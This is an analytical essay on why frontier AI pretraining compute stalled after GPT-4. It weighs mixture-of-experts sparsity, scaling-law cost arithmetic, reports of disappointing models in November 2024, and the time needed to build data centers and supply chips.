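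The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the inefficiency arises because, as the number of experts grows, chips spend more time loading expert parameters and exchanging tokens, and each expert may receive too few tokens at a time to keep a chip busy. A commenter in the online discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated that Behemoth's chips reached only 20% of their peak speed, about half the share for the dense Llama 3.1 405B.

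In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), researchers at Tencent and the University of Macau ran 446 experiments and found that the best share of active parameters falls as a model's total size grows. A design that is too sparse for a small model could therefore suit a very large one, if the hardware can run it.

### How much text a sparse model needs

A compute-optimal sparse model trains on more tokens per active parameter than a dense one, since it has more capacity to use the text and each token takes less compute. According to fits by Tian and colleagues, a model with 7.8% of its experts active should, at 10²² FLOP, train on 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model, with 0.56 times the compute per token. That makes about 3.2 times as many tokens per active parameter.

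Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, uses a rule of thumb for larger models: about 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, 120 per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active, and 240 when one in 32 is. He takes the first number from Llama 3.1 405B, whose ratio of 39 is about twice the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found on different data. It is one analyst's estimate. In his example, a developer has 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a model with one parameter in eight active. With D = 120N, where N is active parameters, the compute formula becomes C = 720N², so

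N = √(5 × 10²⁵ / 720) ≈ 260 billion

and the model needs about 31 trillion tokens. The same calculation for his other two ratios gives:

| Share active | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 40 | 460 billion | 460 billion | 18 trillion |
| 1 in 8 | 120 | 260 billion | 2.1 trillion | 31 trillion |
| 1 in 32 | 240 | 190 billion | 6 trillion | 45 trillion |

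Behemoth is close to the middle row. The commenter on Llama 4 used the same ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter to calculate that a model with 288 billion active parameters needs about 35 trillion tokens, and concluded that Behemoth was roughly compute-optimal. Extending the fits by Tian and colleagues to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 400 billion active parameters and 21 trillion tokens. The two estimates are reasonably close, given that this budget is more than 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments behind the fits. On either estimate, sparsity saves compute partly by using more text, which is a drawback if good text is scarce.

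### Whether sparsity hides growth after GPT-4

GPT-4 was already sparse, so later models gained less from sparsity than a comparison with dense models would suggest. In the Kimi Team's experiments, going from GPT-4's ratio of total to active experts to K2's reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.7. Nesov uses the extra tokens per active parameter to measure the compute saved, which gives a factor of about 2 for going from one active parameter in eight to one in 32. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since GPT-4 had a few very large experts and Tian and colleagues find that smaller, more numerous ones work better, up to a point. With savings of 1.7 to 2, a model with 2.4 times GPT-4's FLOP and K2's sparsity would be equivalent to one with GPT-4's sparsity and four or five times its compute. Sparsity would have to save a factor of about 20 to reach the more than 50-fold increase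 that the earlier trend implied.

The larger models with published designs did not become much sparser. Llama 3.1 405B was dense, and Behemoth had about the same active share as GPT-4. Total parameters also barely grew, from 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 to about 2 trillion in Behemoth. DeepSeek-V3 and K2 were much sparser, but each was trained with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek reports that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o, but sparsity can explain only a small part of that efficiency. V3 has 32 times as many selectable experts as a token uses, and the Kimi Team's figures imply that raising this ratio from 8 to 32 reduces compute by a factor of only about 1.5. The active share has not kept falling, either. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). This is one in 27,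 slightly more than K2's one in 32.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the designs of their leading models from this period, so some may have been sparser than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, so any benefit from sparsity has probably already raised those estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is based on its cost, so it could leave out a gain from sparsity of around twofold.

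Accounting for sparsity also makes the jump before the pause look larger. GPT-3 was dense, as Patel and Wong note. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, total parameters grew about tenfold. Active parameters grew 1.6-fold and training tokens 43-fold, which together gave the roughly 70-fold increase in FLOP. That figure leaves out the gain from switching to a sparse design. If the switch was worth a factor of three, as Nesov's rule suggests, training GPT-4 was equivalent to training a dense model with about 200 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI could not make the same switch again for GPT-5.

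## The view that returns to pretraining had shrunk

Sparser designs account for only a small part of the missing growth in compute. A simpler explanation is that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough to justify their cost. People who hold this view often conflate the claim that the scaling law still held but each further gain cost too much with the claim that large models did worse than the law predicted. The difference matters for later runs because expensive gains become affordable as chips get cheaper, but a bigger budget does not make the scaling law hold again if it has failed.

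### The reports of November 2024

Within about a week in November 2024, three news organizations reported that leading developers were unhappy with their next models. The Information was first, reporting that improvement in the models behind products like ChatGPT appeared to be slowing. Its main example was Orion, which OpenAI released three months later as GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, people at OpenAI told the reporters that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it was not consistently better at programming.

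*OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, Reuters, 2024) cited three people who described "delays and disappointing outcomes" at major laboratories trying to outperform GPT-4. Bloomberg's account, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, had the most detail. Two people said that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted, and that in late summer it did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on. Three people said that the next version of Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. One person said that Anthropic's large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have given its size and the cost of building and running it. Anthropic had announced the model for later that year but never released it.

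The accounts agree with one another, although all the sources are anonymous and the same people may have spoken to more than one newsroom. The comparisons behind the accounts are weaker, partly because OpenAI was still months away from finishing Orion's post-training. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is also a poor comparison, since GPT-4 used about 70 times more compute than GPT-3, while Orion used perhaps ten times more than GPT-4. Bloomberg's sources used a fairer comparison, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which by OpenAI's numbering convention was also about a tenfold increase in compute, and still found Orion's gain smaller. However, they measured that gain against OpenAI's existing models, which the company had been improving since GPT-4 came out.

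The Decoder cited another sign of a plateau, which was that open models had caught up with expensive proprietary ones as the two groups' scores on the MMLU benchmark converged after 2023. But the compute used to train the leading proprietary models had hardly grown since GPT-4, so developers of open models had a nearly fixed target to match and would have caught up whether or not larger runs still brought worthwhile gains.

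### Sutskever's argument

Much of these reports' credibility came from Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist, and been one of the earliest advocates of scaling. He told Hu and Tong that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "everyone is looking for the next thing." He also had a stake in this claim, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was working on an alternative.

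A month later, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." He argued that compute was growing while data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He also compared training data to a fossil fuel (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). His forecast rests on the scarcity of data, which can reduce returns even if the scaling law holds, because adding parameters without adding text shrinks the A/N^α term but leaves B/D^β unchanged.

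Sutskever put the case differently in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, in which companies saw pretraining as a low-risk investment because more compute and data reliably gave a better model. He doubted that this was still the best plan now that runs were so large. Another hundredfold increase would make a difference "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything. His deeper complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For example, a model can excel at hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

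Headlines about the end of scaling went further than Sutskever did. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that three days after the interview, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He objects to spending large amounts of compute on the old recipe, not to large computers themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that in July 2026 his company agreed a deal with Nvidia to increase its compute about tenfold, and that he said it had research "worthy of scaling up".

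### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the most careful case for this view. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) wrote that the scaling up of pretraining compute had "stalled" and concluded that people should expect less progress from compute than they had before. In an online discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he defined scaling as adding more chips to get more practically useful abilities. He thinks this is "running out of steam" for pretraining and soon will be for reinforcement learning and for inference, the computing used to run a model. He is neutral on whether the scaling laws for pretraining will continue to hold.

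Ord compares compute scaling to a tailwind that has driven much of AI progress since 2020, and expects it to weaken by half. Scaling would then still matter, but it would no longer determine who has the best model or how fast the field moves. His estimate is a judgment, and when a reader asked for details, he said only that scaling would be "maybe half as big a deal".

Ord's earlier essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, training compute grew about 2.4-fold in 29 months, or 1.4-fold a year. If methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would have grown only about 4.3-fold a year, which is some 60% of the old pace measured in tenfold steps.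 By this rough estimate, slower growth in compute would by itself produce most of Ord's halving, even if each tenfold step brought as much as before. The compute figures support the claim that pretraining stalled, but not the claim that returns to it shrank.

### What the scaling law implies about cost

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, no amount of compute lowers the irreducible loss E. Returns to scale come from the other two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. If a developer always splits compute optimally, parameters grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and tokens in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into A/N^α and B/D^β gives the same exponent for both terms, so

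reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent about −0.15. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues makes it about −0.18.

| Increase in training compute | Reducible loss removed, published constants | Reducible loss removed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 16% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 30% | 34% |
| 100-fold | 51% | 56% |
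| 1,000-fold | 65% | 71% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute with the published constants and about 50 times as much with the corrected ones. Ord estimates that compute grew about 70-fold with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so each generation roughly halved the reducible loss.

A constant percentage of a shrinking quantity is a shrinking amount. With the corrected constants, a compute-optimal dense model has a reducible loss of 0.174 at GPT-3's compute and 0.082 at GPT-4's, a drop of 0.092. Going a hundred times beyond GPT-4 would bring it to 0.036, a drop of 0.046. (The GPT models used different text and designs, so these numbers show only the general pattern.)

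The cost of a training run rises in proportion to its compute. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of GPT-4's size costs about $30 million, one ten times larger costs $300 million, and one a hundred times larger costs $3 billion. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.028 for an extra $270 million, or about $10 million per 0.001 reduction. The second lowers it by 0.018 for an extra $2.7 billion, or about $150 million per 0.001 reduction.

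Ord's own figure is much larger. He uses the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the whole loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. That law has no term for unpredictable text. In the later formula, the whole loss at GPT-4's compute is about 1.90, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so no run of any size could halve it. Because no model can remove the irreducible part, the reducible loss is the better measure of what a developer gains from spending more on compute. Neither measure shows how valuable the resulting model is, and Ord says that the practical and financial benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures do.

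Each further gain did cost more than the last, but the scaling law had implied this since before GPT-3. By 2024 the sums involved had become much larger. A company that had paid tens of millions of dollars to halve the reducible loss might well refuse to pay billions to halve it again.

### Whether results fell below the law

Showing that a run fell short of the scaling law requires both the loss its developer predicted from smaller runs and the loss it reached. The November reports give neither figure for Orion, Gemini or Claude 3.5 Opus. They describe coding ability, internal expectations and overall impressions of the models.

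A model can meet its predicted loss and still disappoint on all of these. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) points out that the industry has used "scaling" for parameters, compute, data, reinforcement learning and time spent reasoning, but the clear laws cover only how parameters and the amount of text affect loss, and only when the kind of text stays the same. Orion's text probably changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained it partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1, and Bloomberg's sources blamed its weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. If a developer has to add weaker text to make a run larger, the old curve no longer applies, and a model that falls short of it is better evidence of a problem with the text than of a limit to scale.

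Orion's reported progress during training fits the scaling law quite well. Dataconomy reports that Orion reached GPT-4's level after 20% of its training, and infers that the remaining 80% would add little. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, the first 20% used twice GPT-4's compute. Matching GPT-4 at that point is about what one would expect, especially since a model partway through training does worse than one whose training finished with the same compute. The remaining fivefold increase in compute should have removed another 22 to 25% of the reducible loss, a useful but not spectacular gain.

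The same problem affects judgments of finished models. The forum post *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* cites the lukewarm reception of GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as one sign that pretraining was reaching diminishing returns. A commenter replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with recent models that may have had four times the original GPT-4's compute, in which case GPT-4.5 had only about three times their compute. By the table above, a threefold increase removes less than a fifth of the reducible loss, so the result of such a small step is weak evidence about the hundredfold increases still to come.

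Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still willing to bet that scaling laws would continue to hold, even though his company had just shelved a large model. In a podcast that Bloomberg quoted, he called them "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe, and said he wasn't certain they would continue.

### The choice not to build larger models

The best indirect evidence that returns had shrunk is what companies did with their money. Final training runs took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so it could have afforded larger ones. Instead, it followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, which very likely used less compute. Anthropic had finished 3.5 Opus but kept selling the smaller Sonnet. These companies could see loss curves and test results that outsiders could not. If larger runs had still brought large gains, the argument goes, they would have done more of them and used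 the results.

This argument infers what labs value from what they choose, which economists call revealed preference. But a choice shows only how the labs ranked their options. Pretraining could have fallen in that ranking because something else had become more attractive, even if its own returns had not shrunk. One such alternative may have been work on reasoning, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

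Ord suggests dividing compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference in proportion to how much each improves the model per doubling, perhaps 3:1:2. A company that once put all its compute into pretraining would then give it half, even though doubling pretraining compute still improved the model as much as before.

A new method also gives the most improvement per unit of compute at the start. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's early reasoning models, takes almost five doublings but adds only 29% of the base model's compute. A single doubling of pretraining adds another 100%. Even if that doubling improves the model three times as much as a doubling of reinforcement learning, as in Ord's ratio, reinforcement learning gives more than five times the improvement per unit of compute. Sutskever made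 the same point to Patel when he asked whether companies could find "a more productive way of using your compute".

This cannot be the whole explanation, however. Halving pretraining's share of compute accounts for only a factor of two, while compute for the leading models fell short of the earlier trend by a factor of about 20. Also, once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, doubling it is no longer a small addition to the total. Something else must have held developers back, and worse returns to pretraining are only one possibility. A shortage of suitable hardware, or the cost of serving a large model to millions of users, would have led to the same choice even if the scaling law still held. Not all developers made that choice, since xAI used about 17 times GPT-4's compute for Grok 3.

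The choices of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore good evidence that larger pretraining runs were not the best use of their compute in 2024 and 2025, but only weak evidence that a tenfold increase in scale improved models less than it used to.

### What the view predicted for a later, larger run

If gains had only become too expensive, a later run with ten times more compute should reach the loss its developer forecast, removing about a third of the reducible loss. Users should notice a moderate improvement, smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers should also return to larger runs once chips became cheaper or easy gains elsewhere ran out. Ord expects some of this. He suspects companies will go back to "eke what they can" out of pretraining, and that the coming years will look like a mixture of 2025 and the period from 2022 to 2024. In February 2026 he predicted a slight slowdown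 in AI progress that year and an appreciable one from 2027.

If results had become worse than the scaling law predicts, a larger run should have a higher loss than forecast, and the gap should grow with the size of the run. Sutskever's position implies instead that a larger model would score better on most tests but still make mistakes that no competent person would make.

A strong new model would not by itself refute any of these claims, because developers rarely change only the size of a run. Ord's claim is about the gains from adding chips. Sutskever allowed for "souped-up pre-training" with a different recipe, and mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining for Gemini. To separate the effect of size from that of better methods, a developer would have to train models with the same recipe at two very different scales and publish both losses.

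## The view that the hardware for a larger run did not yet exist

Several analysts argue that before 2026 no developer had the hardware for a pretraining run far larger than GPT-4's, which a fair test of returns to scale needs. If they are right, the pause after GPT-4 is poor evidence about scaling, because nobody had yet made another increase in scale as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Nesov has worked out the hardware side of this argument in the most detail. Transformer quotes three others. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that labs had to build projects such as OpenAI's Stargate and xAI's Colossus 2 to reach 100 times GPT-4's compute, and that people should "let the labs cook". Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that "pre-training isn't dead", but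 thought its further progress would come after the easy gains from reasoning ran out. His argument is about the best use of compute and would hold even if chips were plentiful.

### The largest training system in each year

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s. For 2026 he expected 400,000 to 500,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. He rates each of these chips at 2.5 times the speed of an H100. The table takes the lower number for Abilene and converts each system's speed into the largest run it could complete in 90 days at 40% of peak. For 2024, the calculation is:

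10²⁰ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Year | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 90-day run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| 2026 | 400,000 Blackwell | 1 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 150 |

A hundredfold increase therefore takes both two-year steps. The systems of 2024 allowed only the first. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 used roughly 10 and 17 times GPT-4's compute, about as much as such a system could deliver. Nesov's systems grow by a factor of 3.55 a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, a slower rate at which the same increase takes five years. Counting from 2022, the two rates put the first hundredfold system in 2026 or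 2027.

Whether developers could afford a larger run also depends on the cost of building these systems. Renting 100,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $430 million, but *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that somebody must first build the system, which costs $4 billion to $5 billion. Nesov puts the full cost of the Abilene site, including its buildings and power supply, at $40 billion to $45 billion.

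Epoch AI compiles records of individual data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, and these can be used to check Nesov's dates. It measures each site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The last column below again assumes a 90-day run at 40% of peak.

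| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 15 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 29 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 44 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 54 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 | 69 |
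| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 | 101 |

A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute needs about 680,000 H100s for 90 days. No single site had that many until March 2026, so a model trained that way at one site could not have come out before the summer of 2026. The earliest possible date may be later, because Epoch AI counts all the buildings on a site, even if the operator has not linked them into one training system.

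For OpenAI, Nesov's date of 2024 looks too early. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* lists only 29,000 H100-equivalents at the Arizona site from April 2023. It lists 58,000 from January 2025, but OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4.5 by then. Over 122 days at 32% of peak, 29,000 H100s deliver 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the central estimate for GPT-4.5. OpenAI may have done much of the run at other sites, or the second building may have opened earlier than the satellite images suggest. If neither is true, GPT-4.5 used four to five times GPT-4's compute rather than ten times.

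### OpenAI's chips in early 2025

You's argument started from the total number of chips a company had. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000, probably more. If all 200,000 were H100s running at 40% of peak, the run would last 146 days. Finishing in 90 days would take 325,000, or 65% of OpenAI's total. He wrote that committing around half of the company's chips to one run for three months would be "pretty irresponsible".

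OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. According to one estimate in Transformer's article, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which would have left 280,000 GPUs for everything else. Experiments took a large part of the rest. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they commit to a large run, so a developer that stops experimenting to free chips for the run is more likely to waste it.

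Later estimates make the shortage look worse. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it used had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The 386,000 figure corresponds to You's 500,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives it a 90% range of 276,000 to 485,000, while a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 506,000 with a wider range. If OpenAI had 386,000 and used the same 44% for serving, about 216,000 would have remained, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied all of them for four and a half months.

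A lack of hardware does not directly explain the scale of GPT-5. By the same arithmetic, repeating a run of GPT-4.5's estimated size takes about 68,000 H100s for 90 days, or 18% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024, so OpenAI could have spared enough for GPT-5. Epoch AI suggests that the shortage affected GPT-5 less directly, because new post-training methods need a lot of testing and each test takes more compute on a larger model. Applying these methods at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time or more experimental compute than OpenAI had, while competitors were putting it under pressure to release something.

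Josh You also calculated how fast a company's hardware capacity would have to grow to keep up the old convention. Training a model 100 times larger every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he considers unrealistic. Doing so every three years requires nearly fivefold growth a year, which he thinks might be feasible. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which allows a hundredfold increase every 3.3 years.

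### What takes time in building a data center

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt of power, enough for about a million homes, after construction starts. The 1-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The table compares three sites whose records start with the first visible work on the ground. The Colossus dates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and the Abilene dates come from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

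| Site | Work begins | First chips running | At least 100,000 H100-equivalents | At least 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear (Microsoft) | June 2021 | April 2023 | September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 | September 2024 | February 2025 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |

Abilene is a better guide than Goodyear to how fast a new site could be built, because Microsoft built Goodyear in phases over four years. Abilene's first building took 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and seven more followed over the next 13 months. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 509,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, 764,000 in September and just over a million in November, close to the system Nesov had predicted. A 90-day run with 100 times GPT-4's compute therefore could not have finished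 there before December 2026, two and a half years after work began.

Constructing the building takes only part of this time. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI assumes by default that finishing the interior, installing racks of chips and connecting the network will take 150 days, or longer if the power or cooling is late. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and filling the first building with about 50,000 chips took roughly three months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a similar installation time in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but had cut it to weeks by late 2025.

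Connecting a data center to the electricity grid can take longer than constructing it. At Abilene, an existing 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings, but the site also needed a substation five times larger, which was only nearing completion in January 2026. Ten gas turbines were also going up beside the buildings. In April 2026, after Oracle indicated that only 200 megawatts were running, Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

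Chip release dates also limited how soon a larger run could start. Nvidia began selling Blackwell around the end of 2024, so Abilene could not have been filled with those chips earlier, even if the buildings had gone up faster. Nesov expects a similar wait for a later Nvidia system, which is announced for 2027 but which he expects to be mostly installed only in 2029. After installation, the developer still has to get the new system to work as one machine. A commenter on Nesov's essay argues that AI progress trails hardware because companies need time to learn how to manage much larger runs and to find the text for them.

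### The objection that xAI built quickly

xAI had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis little more than four months after work began. If a new company could do that, the objection goes, richer and more experienced ones could have done it too, and long construction times are an excuse.

xAI saved time by starting with a former Electrolux factory instead of an empty field. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes how power then lagged behind the chips, so that xAI had to bring up the site in stages. It was waiting for a second substation in March 2025 and a third that autumn. Its chips cost billions as well, with Epoch AI putting the first 100,000 at $5.3 billion including the site.

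The stronger reply is that even this fast build was too small for a hundredfold run. Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, would have needed about ten months for one. Bisnow reports in *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* that xAI bought the warehouse for its next site, Colossus 2, in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later. Epoch AI forecast that the site would pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. Epoch AI's later records show only 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, and its *Colossus 2* lists 1.1 million by August. So even xAI, which builds unusually fast, had to wait until the spring or summer of 2026 for a site that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 90 days.

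The objection refutes the weaker claim that hardware kept everyone close to GPT-4's scale, since Grok 3 went well beyond it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used about a twentieth of the compute implied by the old trend, which was about 50 times GPT-4's. If the practical limit for a model released that summer was 100,000 H100s, enough for 15 times GPT-4's compute, hardware explains a factor of about three in the shortfall and other causes explain the remaining factor of about six. This split is rough, because a developer could have run for longer than 90 days, and OpenAI may not have had 100,000 H100s in one place.

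Hardware explains more of the shortfall for models released in 2024, which developers trained on the clusters available in 2023 and early 2024. In the discussion of *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, Nesov takes 20,000 H100s as typical of the largest clusters in that period. Four months on such a cluster gives about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or four times GPT-4's compute. The 2024 models used between 1.3 and 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, so their developers could have trained larger models, but not far above four times GPT-4's compute.

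### The objection that Google had enough chips

This view is harder to defend for Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs alone matched the computing power of at least 600,000 H100s, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* puts all of Google's chips at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A million H100-equivalents could complete a run with about 150 times GPT-4's compute in 90 days. Google's largest run with a published estimate, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute.

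Most of those chips were used for other work. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini for business customers. The rest also has to support products such as recommendation systems. You guesses that Google DeepMind has slightly under half of the total. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply a share of about 40%, or 1.6 million of the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation. With the same share a year earlier, DeepMind would have had 400,000 to 600,000. That is fewer than a 90-day hundredfold run needs, even if DeepMind used none for experiments or for serving Gemini.

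Google's chips were also scattered, but this is weaker support for the view because several of its sites are close together. In August 2024 its largest site on Epoch AI's list, in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2024, Papillion and two nearby sites, in Omaha and Council Bluffs, had about 183,000 in total. Google could plausibly have linked them, since it had already trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across more than one data center. Running at 40% of peak for 90 days, the three sites could have supplied 27 times GPT-4's training compute.

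Google therefore had enough chips in 2024 to train a model with 10 or 20 times GPT-4's compute, but not 100 times. It may have trained Gemini 2.5 Pro at that smaller scale, though the model's compute is unknown. If it did not, the reason must have been something other than a shortage of chips.

### Training across several sites

The size of the largest single site does not firmly limit the size of a run if developers can link data centers. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, although Transformer notes that training this way is less efficient, and OpenAI had trouble with it. But Nesov warns against treating a company's total number of chips as a guide to its largest run, because most of the chips are in smaller clusters that serve users and run experiments.

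Linking sites could have let OpenAI train a larger GPT-5, but not one that followed the convention of a hundredfold increase in compute, because it did not have enough chips in total. Even if OpenAI had linked every chip it had at the end of 2024, shut down ChatGPT and stopped all research, it would have fallen short. With 386,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of peak, it could have completed a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or 57 times GPT-4's compute. With 485,000, the top of Epoch AI's main range, it could have reached 71 times. If its capacity grew steadily through 2025, OpenAI did not reach the 680,000 needed for a hundredfold run until about May, three months before it released GPT-5.

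### Lead times and earlier spending

Work at Abilene began 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. If OpenAI and its partners had started at the release and kept to the same schedule, the first building would have been ready in July 2024. To that extent, the lack of hardware resulted from a decision about when to build, which the construction schedule does not explain.

Ordering a hundredfold system in early 2023 would have been a very large financial risk. At Nesov's figure of about $45,000 per H100, including its share of the network and building, 680,000 H100s would have cost $31 billion, more than four times OpenAI's entire cloud computing bill for 2024 ($6.8 billion). A company would have had to commit that money a few months after ChatGPT's launch, before it could know how much people would pay for such models.

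Money alone might not have been enough. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* puts Nvidia's entire 2023 production at around 1 million H100-equivalents, so one such system would have taken two-thirds of it. In the discussion of that article, its author calls TSMC, which manufactures the chips, a large part of the bottleneck. Production rose in response to demand. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But this growth started from a small base, which reflected what chip makers and their customers had expected before ChatGPT.

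Lead times were therefore an independent cause only over about two years. By the time GPT-4 came out, no realistic decision by OpenAI could have given it a hundredfold system in 2024. Over a longer period, the amount of hardware depends on how much companies expect to gain from it, which is also the subject of the argument about shrinking returns.

Companies' later spending plans give some evidence on that argument. They kept building data centers after reports in November 2024 that larger models were disappointing. In 2025 Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centers, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. Companies that had lost faith in larger models would hardly have needed so many chips for pretraining, but they may have wanted them for other work. The same chips can serve users or run reinforcement learning, and OpenAI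 divided its compute about evenly between serving and research in 2025. The plans therefore show that companies expected to need far more compute, but not that they intended to use it for pretraining.

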